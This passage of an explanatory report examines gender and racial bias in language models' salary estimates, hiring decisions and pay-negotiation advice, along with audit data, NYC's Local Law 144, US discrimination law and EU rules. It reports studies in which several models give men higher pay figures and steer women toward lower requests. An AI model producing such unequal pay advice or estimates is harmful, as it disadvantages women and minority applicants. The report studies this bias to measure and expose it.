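The researchers took 2,484 résumés from a public collection and wrote twelve versions of each, for a woman and a man in each of six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White). Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in four ways:

- the name and title, such as "Mrs. Nancy Wright" or "Mr. Daniel Hill"
- the pronouns after the name
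- a passage about affiliations and, for some groups, languages, which was the same for women and men
- words about personality and leadership, such as "sympathetic" for women and "strong" for men

Five models estimated a salary for every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All five are old for a study from late 2026. Each model played two roles, a recruiter under time pressure with no bias training and a senior human resources expert trained in ethics or fairness.

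When the prompt told the model to use the entire profile, men's versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, and in every racial group within each combination. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, or $756 to $2,715. The largest gap, for Llama as the expert, is probably too high because the researchers produced its White and Native American estimates in a separate run, and the gap in the other four groups was about 1.8%.

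These differences are small for any one applicant. Within a racial group, the man's version got the higher pay estimate in only 52% to 56% of pairs, counting ties as half.

Race affected the estimates less consistently. For the recruiter role, the researchers compared every pair of racial groups separately for women and men, making 30 comparisons per model. The differences were significant in 19 comparisons for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, five for Mistral and none for Llama. Among the twelve versions, Asian men ranked highest by estimated salary on average and White women lowest.

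That order is weak evidence of bias. The Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions listed another language, and the Black versions listed an engineering society and mentoring in science, all of which an employer might pay for. The White versions listed an alumni network and local volunteering, and the models seldom identified them as White.

### Whether the gender gap depends on race

Women and men of the same race had the same affiliations, so the affiliations can't explain the gap between them. The table shows how much higher the men's estimates were in the recruiter role.

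| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Arab | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $1,102 | $920 | $1,039 | $1,196 | $1,105 | $1,428 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $927 | $1,175 | $1,066 | $690 | $878 | $659 |
| DeepSeek | $1,898 | $2,326 | $2,117 | $1,917 | $1,638 | $1,646 |
| Llama | $1,997 | $1,684 | $1,813 | $2,625 | $2,407 | $1,960 |
| Mistral | $958 (not significant) | $2,944 | $1,846 | $2,031 | $2,528 | $2,365 |

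The gap between Black women and Black men is the widest of the six in three models and the narrowest in the other two.

DeepSeek's pay estimates show that race and gender can interact without Black women ranking last. Compared with its estimates for White men, DeepSeek's estimates were $1,898 lower for White women and $1,271 higher for Black men. If those differences simply added, the estimate for Black women would be $627 lower than for White men. It was $1,055 lower, which gives an interaction contrast of −$428, but it was still $843 higher than the estimate for White women.

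The researchers didn't test these contrasts directly. A rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that most of the contrasts between Black and White candidates could be due to chance. Two are more than twice their standard error: −$1,986 for Mistral as the recruiter and −$466 for GPT-4o-mini as the expert. These two are weak evidence, given how many comparisons the data allow.

The direction also conflicts with Nghiem and colleagues' salary offers, where most contrasts were positive. Here, leaving out Llama as the expert, 20 of the 27 contrasts for Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates are negative. All 27 reuse the same White comparison groups, so they are weaker evidence than 27 separate results would be. Still, the two studies together give no good reason to expect a stable interaction between race and gender in models' pay estimates.

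Llama's results as the expert show an apparent interaction between race and gender that probably reflects a technical problem rather than an effect of being an Asian woman. The gender gap was $4,608 for White candidates and $270 for Asian candidates, a difference of more than $4,300. But the White estimates came from the separate run, where the median salary was $66,200, compared with $108,000 for the groups in the main run. Something about the separate run changed the estimates for everyone in it.

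### How much comes from the name and how much from the wording

Every woman's version had warmer words and every man's version had more assertive ones, so the main experiment can't show whether the models responded to gender or to the description. The wording was also the same in all six racial groups, so finding a gap in every group is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

In a follow-up, the researchers tested four of the models (OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5) on Black and White versions of 300 résumés. They kept the original women's and men's versions and added two mixed ones, with a man's name line above the women's wording and a woman's name line above the men's. The name line includes the title and pronouns.

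The effect of the name line is the average difference between a man's and a woman's name line with the same wording. The effect of the wording is the average difference between the men's and women's wording under the same name line. The two effects add up to the full gap. With Llama as the recruiter, a man's name line added $1,171 and the men's wording added $2,059, so the name line accounted for 36% of the $3,230 gap.

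The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average estimate for the original women's versions. A positive number means the estimate was higher with the man's name line or the men's wording.

| Model and role | Name line | Wording | Full gap | Name line's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% | – |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% | 59% |
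| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% | 36% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert | −0.19% (not significant) | +1.49% | +1.29% | – |
| DeepSeek, expert | +0.45% (not significant) | +1.51% | +1.96% | – |
| Llama, expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% | 54% |
| Mistral, expert | +0.47% (not significant) | +2.85% | +3.32% | – |

The wording mattered in all eight cases and the name line clearly mattered in four. With only 300 résumés, the shares are approximate.

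Some of the wording effect may be reasonable. A man's version could describe the candidate as a "board committee chair" and a woman's as a "people manager", and someone who has chaired a board committee might well command a higher salary. However, when both versions used "business leader" in the main experiment, the gap stayed positive in all ten combinations of model and role and was statistically significant in six.

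GPT-4o-mini gives lower pay estimates to people whose colleagues call them caring and supportive, and deleting names from applications would not remove this effect. An audit that changed only the name line would probably find no penalty for women. Whether this effect harms women in practice depends on how often real résumés describe women and men differently, which this experiment can't show because the researchers chose the words.

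### Hired more often but paid less

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models for a hiring decision and a salary for the same résumés. They chose 120 résumés from the same public collection, five from each of 24 fields. They signalled gender with either common first names or neutral names followed by pronouns, and did not vary race. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis, so the models are older ones, namely GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an early Gemini, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

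Each model separately rated a candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decided whether to hire them, and chose a total pay offer. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to be hired and usually got higher qualification ratings. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. Across all fields, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. The widest gap in any field was in consulting, where Mistral, in one version of the test, offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men.

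The hiring result is less solid than the average suggests. With gendered first names and the plainest prompt, the difference in hiring was statistically significant in only two of six models. The largest preference appeared with one of the prompts that Gerszberg and colleagues wrote to reduce bias, which made Llama 2 13B up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

An audit that combines hiring and pay into one number can hide either gap. Suppose a model hires 57% of women at $97,000 and 50% of men at $100,000. If rejected applicants count as $0, the average is about $55,300 for women and $50,000 for men, so women seem to do better. Yet each woman hired earns 3% less than a man with the same résumé.

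Company records can lead to the opposite mistake because they show salaries only for people who got the job. Suppose two résumés are worth $100,000 and $80,000, and the employer receives each under a man's name and a woman's name. A model that favors women might hire both women but only the stronger man. The women it hires then average $90,000 and the man earns $100,000, although the model set the same salary for identical résumés. Gerszberg and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a salary for every candidate, whatever the hiring decision.

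Newer models can also behave differently on hiring and pay. Gao and colleagues found no significant gender gap when GPT-5.4-mini decided who should get a phone interview. But the same model recommends higher salaries to men when applicants ask it for advice, according to *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, an October 2026 study. An employer who tested only the model's interview decisions would not detect the gap in its salary advice.

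### What models tell applicants to ask for

An employer that uses a model to set salaries can compare the figures for all its candidates, but an applicant who asks for advice sees only one figure and can't know what someone else would have received.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) had models advise users applying for jobs in Denver on what salary to request first. Each user gave one personal detail, such as being female, Hispanic or a refugee. The jobs were junior and senior posts in five fields, including law, medicine and engineering. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B answered each request 30 times.

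Sorokovikova and colleagues compared sexes, ethnic groups and types of migrant separately. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 were statistically significant, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Women often got lower pay figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than people who called themselves expatriates. When the models answered exam questions, only five of 720 comparisons were significant, so a model can treat groups almost equally on a knowledge test and still give them unequal advice about pay.

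Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the details with the highest average salaries into one persona, a "Male Asian expatriate", and those with the lowest into another, a "Female Hispanic refugee". The male persona received significantly higher salary figures in 35 of 40 tests. They conclude that the biases tend to compound, but do not report an overall average for the combined gap.

This result shows that the differences don't cancel when someone belongs to several disadvantaged groups. It doesn't show an interaction, because separate penalties for sex, ethnicity and migrant status could add up to the same gap. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three types of migrant make 24 combinations, and the experiment tested only the two expected to be farthest apart. Migrant status changed along with race and gender, so the comparison can't show how a Hispanic woman who isn't a refugee would fare.

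Few people would state their sex, ethnicity and migrant status when asking about salary, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have this information.

An earlier study by R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues, published in *PLOS One* in 2025, also tested salary advice, using only GPT models. They varied the applicant's pronouns and university, and set the job in the San Francisco Bay Area. Sorokovikova and colleagues chose Denver because they thought the Bay Area's technology salaries and liberal politics made it unrepresentative.

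The October 2026 study is the best evidence on recent models, but it varied only gender. In its first experiment, applicants stated their gender and asked open-ended questions about negotiating for one of three professional jobs. Across 6,000 requests, the recommended salary averaged $2,408 higher for men than for women of the same age applying for the same job.

The second experiment used names and pronouns instead, with 20,000 requests to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four recommended higher pay for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude and averaged $5,820. Without Claude, the average would be about $2,500, so a woman's choice of assistant could matter more than the overall average suggests.

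Differences in the rest of the advice could widen the pay gap. When the models ranked 25 things to negotiate, they ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. None of the applicants had mentioned children or a wish to work from home. A woman who followed this advice might ask for a lower salary and also push less for stock options.

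The second experiment used only stereotypically White names, so it compared White women with White men. A Black or Hispanic woman could face a larger gap, a smaller one or none. The study also didn't test whether applicants follow the advice or whether their pay changes when they do.

### Predicting a salary or recommending one

If employers pay women less than men with the same résumé, an accurate salary forecast will be lower for a woman. *Before a Human Reads the Name* prompted the models to "predict" each candidate's salary, so part or all of the 1% to 3% gap could be accurate.

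The results by race weaken the explanation that the models were simply forecasting what employers pay. American census figures show that Black and Hispanic workers earn less than White workers of the same gender. But DeepSeek, as the recruiter, estimated higher salaries for Black women and men than for White women and men, and GPT-3.5 estimated $508 more for Black women than for White women. The models reproduced the direction of the real gender gap but not of the real racial gap. The comparison is imperfect because the census figures don't compare people with identical résumés and the résumé versions differed in their affiliations.

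Even a perfectly accurate salary forecast can be the wrong basis for an offer. Gerszberg and colleagues asked what the employer would pay, which is the employer's decision. An employer that offers a woman $97,000 because other employers would pay her that, while offering an equally qualified man $100,000, is discriminating even if the forecast is right. If many employers set pay this way, the forecasts help cause the gap they predict, and future models that learn from those salaries could keep predicting it after its original cause had disappeared.

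An applicant who asks for a target salary, by contrast, needs to know how much the employer might agree to pay her. Similar women's past salaries are a poor guide to that, partly because they reflect any low requests those women made.

Giving women a lower figure has two reasonable defenses. Women may on average value flexible work more and accept less money in return. Employers may also react badly when a woman asks for a high salary, so a cautious request could be in her interest. The October 2026 study answers the first defense by arguing that applying a group average to a woman who hasn't stated her preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. It also cites research in which women and men differed less in their stated preference for family-friendly jobs once they could see the long-term cost in pay.

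That reply seems right for advice, where the model can ask what the applicant wants. The second defense is harder to dismiss, because a risk of backlash would be useful information. But a model that lowers the number without telling her makes the choice for her. It could instead give everyone the same salary range, explain the risk and let her decide.

The wording of the request changes both the size of the gap and its meaning. *Before a Human Reads the Name* repeated the salary question with an instruction to judge by the name only, although the prompt still contained the full résumé. The gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role, rising from $2,088 to $4,846 for Mistral as the recruiter. Llama's average gap shrank in both roles. The growth is partly what one would expect from a forecast, since gender carries more weight when there is less other information to use. The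 instruction may also have drawn attention to the name.

Telling a model to act as an expert with fairness training did not reliably narrow the gap. With the full profile, it did so significantly only in GPT-3.5, by $321. It often changed salary estimates for everyone by much more, lowering Mistral's by 9.4% and raising Llama's by 7.2%, though differences in how the researchers ran the models may explain some of this. Gerszberg and colleagues likewise found that neither appealing to diversity and fairness nor asking for reasons consistently reduced the gaps. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

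A direct test of whether pay gaps differ between predictions and recommendations would give a model the same résumé and change only the question: what will this person earn, what should the employer offer, or what should the applicant request? *Before a Human Reads the Name* used only the first question, Gerszberg and colleagues only the second, and Sorokovikova and colleagues only the third. The three studies also used different models and described candidates differently, so comparing their pay gaps can't show how much the question itself matters.

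## Evidence from deployed hiring systems and required bias audits

Researchers know much less about how hiring systems treat real applicants than about how models respond to invented ones, because employers and software vendors rarely release their records. Most of the public evidence comes from one large study of a single vendor and from the bias audits that New York City has required since 2023. The vendor's software was not a language model, so the study's results don't apply directly to GPT-3.5 or Claude.

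### The four-fifths rule

American federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978. An auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's selection rate. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, as calling it "merely a rule of thumb".

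Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of four groups and selects 50% of White men, 46% of White women, 46% of Black men and 38% of Black women.

| Comparison | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 42% and 48% | 0.875 |
| Black and White applicants | 42% and 48% | 0.875 |
| Black women and White men | 38% and 50% | 0.76 |

The employer passes by gender and by race but fails on Black women. Part of their shortfall comes from an interaction between race and gender. If the two penalties of 4 points only added, the employer would select 42% of Black women, and the ratio would pass at 0.84. But purely additive penalties can produce almost the same ratios. If each penalty were 6 points, the selection rates would be 50%, 44%, 44% and 38%, Black women's ratio would still be 0.76, and both single-axis ratios would be about 0.87.

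Whether a gap is statistically significant also depends on the number of applicants. A gap of 12 points would be very unlikely to occur by chance with 1,000 people in each group, but it easily could with 50. The employer would need about 130 people per group for the gap to be statistically significant.

In questions and answers from 1979, the federal agencies told employers that they did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women and White men. The agencies reasoned that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to adversely affect a subgroup, but that reasoning fails in the example above. They added, however, that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could suggest discrimination.

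### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its own database. The model scored every applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Employers were very likely to reject the rest without anyone reading their applications.

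Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics passes by that measure, as its own researchers had reported. Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.32% and 14.74%.

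Pooling results across jobs hid these gaps because a group with a low recommendation rate for one job can have a high rate for another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend equal shares of men and women overall. If Black applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected race, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced.

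The main text reports these results by race, and an appendix reports them by race and gender combined. The last two columns of the table cover positions with adverse impact on the group in each row.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Share of positions | Share of the group's applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.48% | 43.84% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.67% | 35.43% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 6.70% | 19.61% |
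| Asian men | 54.1% | 5.23% | 19.47% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 1.21% | 2.72% |
| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 1.29% | 4.30% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| White men | 58.3% | 0.47% | 0.90% |

Black women and Black men both have higher shares in the last column than the 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole. This is possible because the appendix compares each combined group with the most selected combined group, not the most selected race. The most selected combined group usually has the higher selection rate, so more positions with many applicants fall below 0.8. The difference between 43.84% and 25.87% therefore doesn't show that gender adds 18 points to the burden on Black women.

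Comparing Black women with Black men is safer. The models recommended Black women slightly more often overall, and fewer positions had an adverse impact on them. But a larger share of Black women's applications went to positions that did, so the result depends on where people applied as well as how the models scored them.

Gender by itself made little difference. Only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women. In the overall recommendation rates, the interaction contrast is about +1 percentage point between Black and White applicants and −2 percentage points between Asian and White applicants. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the results for race and gender combined resemble the results by race, regardless of gender, and the figures mostly support this conclusion.

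An applicant may also be screened by the same vendor at several employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues did not find this pattern in Kline and colleagues' callback data. Employers that share a vendor can therefore reject the same applicants more often than employers that screen separately.

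Only 40% of applicants in the study reported their race, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. They also saw recommendations but not final hiring decisions.

### Why selection rates and name experiments can disagree

The pymetrics models scored applicants using data from games and did not use names, so a correspondence experiment that changed names would have found no effect, even for the positions with adverse impact. The gaps came from how applicants played and which ways of playing the models scored higher.

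A model can also penalize a group without lowering its impact ratio below 1. Suppose the Black women who apply to a company have stronger résumés than the White men, so that a model would select 55% of the Black women and 50% of the White men if it saw no names. If seeing the names lowers the Black women's selection rate by 5 percentage points, the model selects 50% of each group. The impact ratio in the company's records is then 1, and only an experiment could reveal the penalty.

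Adverse impact affected 10.62% of pymetrics positions. Bommasani and colleagues cite a count from Kline and colleagues in which employers discriminated against Black names in 7% of positions in the correspondence study. We can't tell from these figures whether software is fairer than people, because selection rates also reflect applicants' experience, education and choice of jobs, which a name experiment holds constant.

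American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, and scoring a résumé lower because the name on it suggests a particular race or gender is evidence of it. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another without a sufficient business reason. Plaintiffs usually begin by comparing the groups' selection rates, but a low ratio doesn't settle the case, because the employer can argue that the practice is job-related and necessary.

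### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic men and Black women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website.

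The ratio compares groups' selection rates or, if the tool gives scores, the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The median comparison can miss disparities among high scorers, because the same small difference in scores can pass the four-fifths rule at the median and fail it at a stricter cutoff. An employer who interviews only the top 1% could therefore accurately publish a passing ratio even if its interview selections fail the rule.

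The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. In the city's worked example, the lowest ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race. Among the 14 combined groups, only Native American women fall below 0.8, at 0.789. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so the auditor could omit their ratio. However, the group is so small that its ratio is weak evidence of either bias or fairness. The tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

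In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women overall but 0.33 for Asian women, because only three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish these results and keep using the tool.

Other limits follow from the definitions:

- The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who treats a model's score as one factor among several equal ones falls outside it.
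- It covers decisions about whom to hire or promote, so a model that only suggests salaries needs no audit.
- The audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, but not age or disability.
- Employers must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rule doesn't oblige them to provide one.
- Auditors may pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's example seems to merge different positions too, which is how pymetrics passed.

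### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits for more than a year and found 116, in 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined a much smaller collection of 13 audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the ratios in them were above 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations). If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one that did. The 53% is therefore less alarming, since some failures in small groups will be due to chance.

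Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results with a failing ratio, a non-White group's rate was below four-fifths of a White group's. They found fewer clear trends in the other 59%. They don't report separately how often the ratios for Black or Hispanic women failed, so their totals can't show which combination of race and gender fares worst.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could fall if all these applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected every one. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

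Some audits don't measure how a tool treats real applicants. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of reports used it. One auditor filled in the applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit based on random scores will tend to show equal treatment of large groups whatever the tool does.

### Employers who publish nothing

Wright and colleagues checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 of the notices that applicants should receive, according to *New Research*, Consumer Reports' summary of their study. The employers without a published audit may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software counts as an automated employment decision tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

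The published audits are a poor sample because an employer whose audit shows a low ratio for Black women has a reason to keep it private, since publishing it could invite a lawsuit. The researchers suggest that lawyers may advise clients that ignoring the law is less risky than complying. The true share of tools with failing ratios could therefore be higher than 53%.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

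The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, a serious omission because an applicant who has never seen a notice has little reason to complain. Enforcement may still become stricter. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells employers to expect a more aggressive department under its new commissioner, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

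### Combined claims under Title VII

The trial judge in the General Motors case refused to let Black women combine race and sex discrimination in one claim, but later appeals courts have mostly allowed such claims. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer treats Black men and White women fairly. The court noted that Title VII lists race, color, religion, sex "or" national origin, and that the House of Representatives had rejected an amendment to limit the ban to discrimination "solely" because of sex.

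The Ninth Circuit recognized claims combining race and sex in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994). The trial court had ruled partly in the law school's favor because the school had considered an Asian man and a White woman for the job. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning because Asian women may face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor White women share. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Jack Hotel* (2020), the Tenth Circuit allowed women over 40 to bring a Title VII claim combining sex and age. The EEOC's compliance manual has also long recognized combined claims.

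The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on claims that combine race and sex discrimination, but a Black woman can bring one in much of the country. *Multiple Disadvantages* (Best, Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined decades of federal discrimination rulings and found that plaintiffs with intersectional claims were about half as likely to win as others. The cases may have differed in strength, so the gap doesn't prove that judges were biased against these plaintiffs.

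### The federal retreat and the Workday case

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending employers' reports on the demographics of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Those reports help measure disparate impact, and New York City's Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from one of them. If the reports end, the city might have to write its own categories.

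According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, in October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination. These appear to be the *Uniform Guidelines*, the source of the four-fifths rule.

However, an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue over it. States can also act on their own, and Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

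The best-known private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which Derek Mobley and three other applicants argue that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against them. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because it was plausible that they had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let more of the case against Workday proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs can use California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. One plaintiff can also argue that the software detects illness from signs such as employment gaps for medical leave.

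The judge dismissed a claim by another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, that the software disadvantages Asian Americans. The earlier race claims concerned only Black applicants, and the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add a new one. Without the dismissed claim, Rowe would struggle to argue in this case that the software harms Asian women in particular.

The order doesn't decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. As Maatman and colleagues describe them, the claims treat race, sex, age and disability separately. The court could find a vendor responsible for its software without deciding how to treat a low impact ratio that appears only for Black women.

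### European Union rules

European law long had a gap like the one in the General Motors ruling. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a retired lecturer argued that a pension rule denying his same-sex partner a survivor's pension discriminated by age and sexual orientation together. The EU's Court of Justice held that combining two grounds does not create a separate category of discrimination when neither ground establishes discrimination alone. An employer could rely on that reasoning if its outcomes differed between combinations of sex and ethnicity but the averages were equal by sex and by ethnicity.

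Under Article 3 of the EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, pay discrimination includes intersectional discrimination, defined as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnic origin, age or disability. Courts may consider the combination when they set compensation, and national penalties may also reflect it. Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

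Under the same article, employers need not collect extra data on grounds other than sex. Large employers must report the pay gap between women and men, but not the gap between, for example, Black women and White men. A woman bringing a combined claim may therefore have no company figures to support it. The directive may also help her, because employers must tell applicants the starting pay or its range and may not ask what they earned before. That should help keep a model from basing its offers on previous salaries, which GPT-4 followed closely in Salinas and colleagues' experiment.

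The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The Act doesn't require separate results for combined groups. If a regulator read "discrimination" as narrowly as the court did in *Parris*, a bias that affects only Black women might not count as prohibited discrimination, though the reference to fundamental rights is broad enough to cover it.

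The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties, which is the date Bommasani and colleagues give. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring systems, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers and vendors may have to comply later than the original date.

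## What a name signals, and why studies disagree

Most hiring and pay experiments on language models change an applicant's name and report the result as an effect of race and gender, though strictly they measure the effect of the name. If a model scores a résumé lower under the name Lakisha Washington than under Emily Becker, the name caused the difference, but the race it suggests may not be the full reason, because the two names differ in other ways too. An applicant called Lakisha gets the lower score whatever the reason, but the reason matters for predicting how the same model would treat a Black woman called Nicole.

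### What else a name suggests

Names also convey education, income and citizenship, according to research by Charles Crabtree and colleagues cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. If a model gives lower scores to names it associates with poverty, and those names are more common among Black women, a name experiment will show a racial gap.

Age is another possible confound, since Susan and Lori suggest an older woman than Emily does. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of job candidates. The models picked candidates over 45 less often than those under 35, by 1 to 13 percentage points, while the race gaps in the same models were at most about 5 points. Bone and colleagues put a graduation year on every profile, so the name was not the only clue to age, but many experiments don't include one.

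*Before a Human Reads the Name* found that when GPT-3.5 acted as a recruiter, its pay gap between men and women was $570 wider if the woman's title was "Mrs." rather than "Ms."

The number of tokens in a name and how often the name occurs in text can also confound results, regardless of what people associate with it. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found that the number of tokens and the race, ethnicity and gender a name suggested each affected how models answered questions about social situations. In Wilson and Caliskan's résumé rankings, the advantage for White names reversed when the researchers used equally common names.

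The rule for choosing names can create such differences. Nghiem and colleagues kept names whose bearers had at least an 80% chance of belonging to one racial group. Suppose White people outnumber Black people five to one in the records, and ignore other groups. A name equally common in both groups then belongs to a White person 83% of the time, so it counts as a White name. To count as a Black name, it must be at least 20 times as common among Black people as among White people. The rule therefore includes ordinary White names but only highly distinctive Black ones, so the results may not apply to the many Black women with ordinary names.

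Adding a surname can also signal religion or national origin, and a model could respond to these instead of race. Among the surnames that Bone and colleagues took from Kline and colleagues, those for White candidates include Stoltzfus and Yoder, which are common among the Amish, and those for Black candidates include Muhammad and Pierre.

### When a confound looks like an interaction

Men and women of the same race share these surnames, so a reaction to the surname alone can widen the race gap but cancels out of the interaction contrast. Reactions to first names don't cancel this way. Nine of the 19 first names for Black women on the list begin with "La", and three of those are spellings of one name (Lakeisha, Lakesha and Lakisha). The other three groups have no similar cluster.

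Suppose a model ignores race and gender but takes two points off any résumé whose first name splits into three or more tokens. If 60% of the Black women's names are that long, compared with 10% of the names in every other group, Black women lose 1.2 points on average and each other group loses 0.2. The interaction contrast is −1, the same as if the model took an extra point off every Black woman's résumé.

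Bone and colleagues use roughly 500 full names per group, made by combining only 19 first names with 26 surnames. They argue that such confounds are unlikely because a diverse set of names would have to share the same association. But adding surnames can't remove an association that many of the first names share. A better check is to compare results name by name and to match the groups on name frequency and number of tokens.

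### Whether models recognize the race

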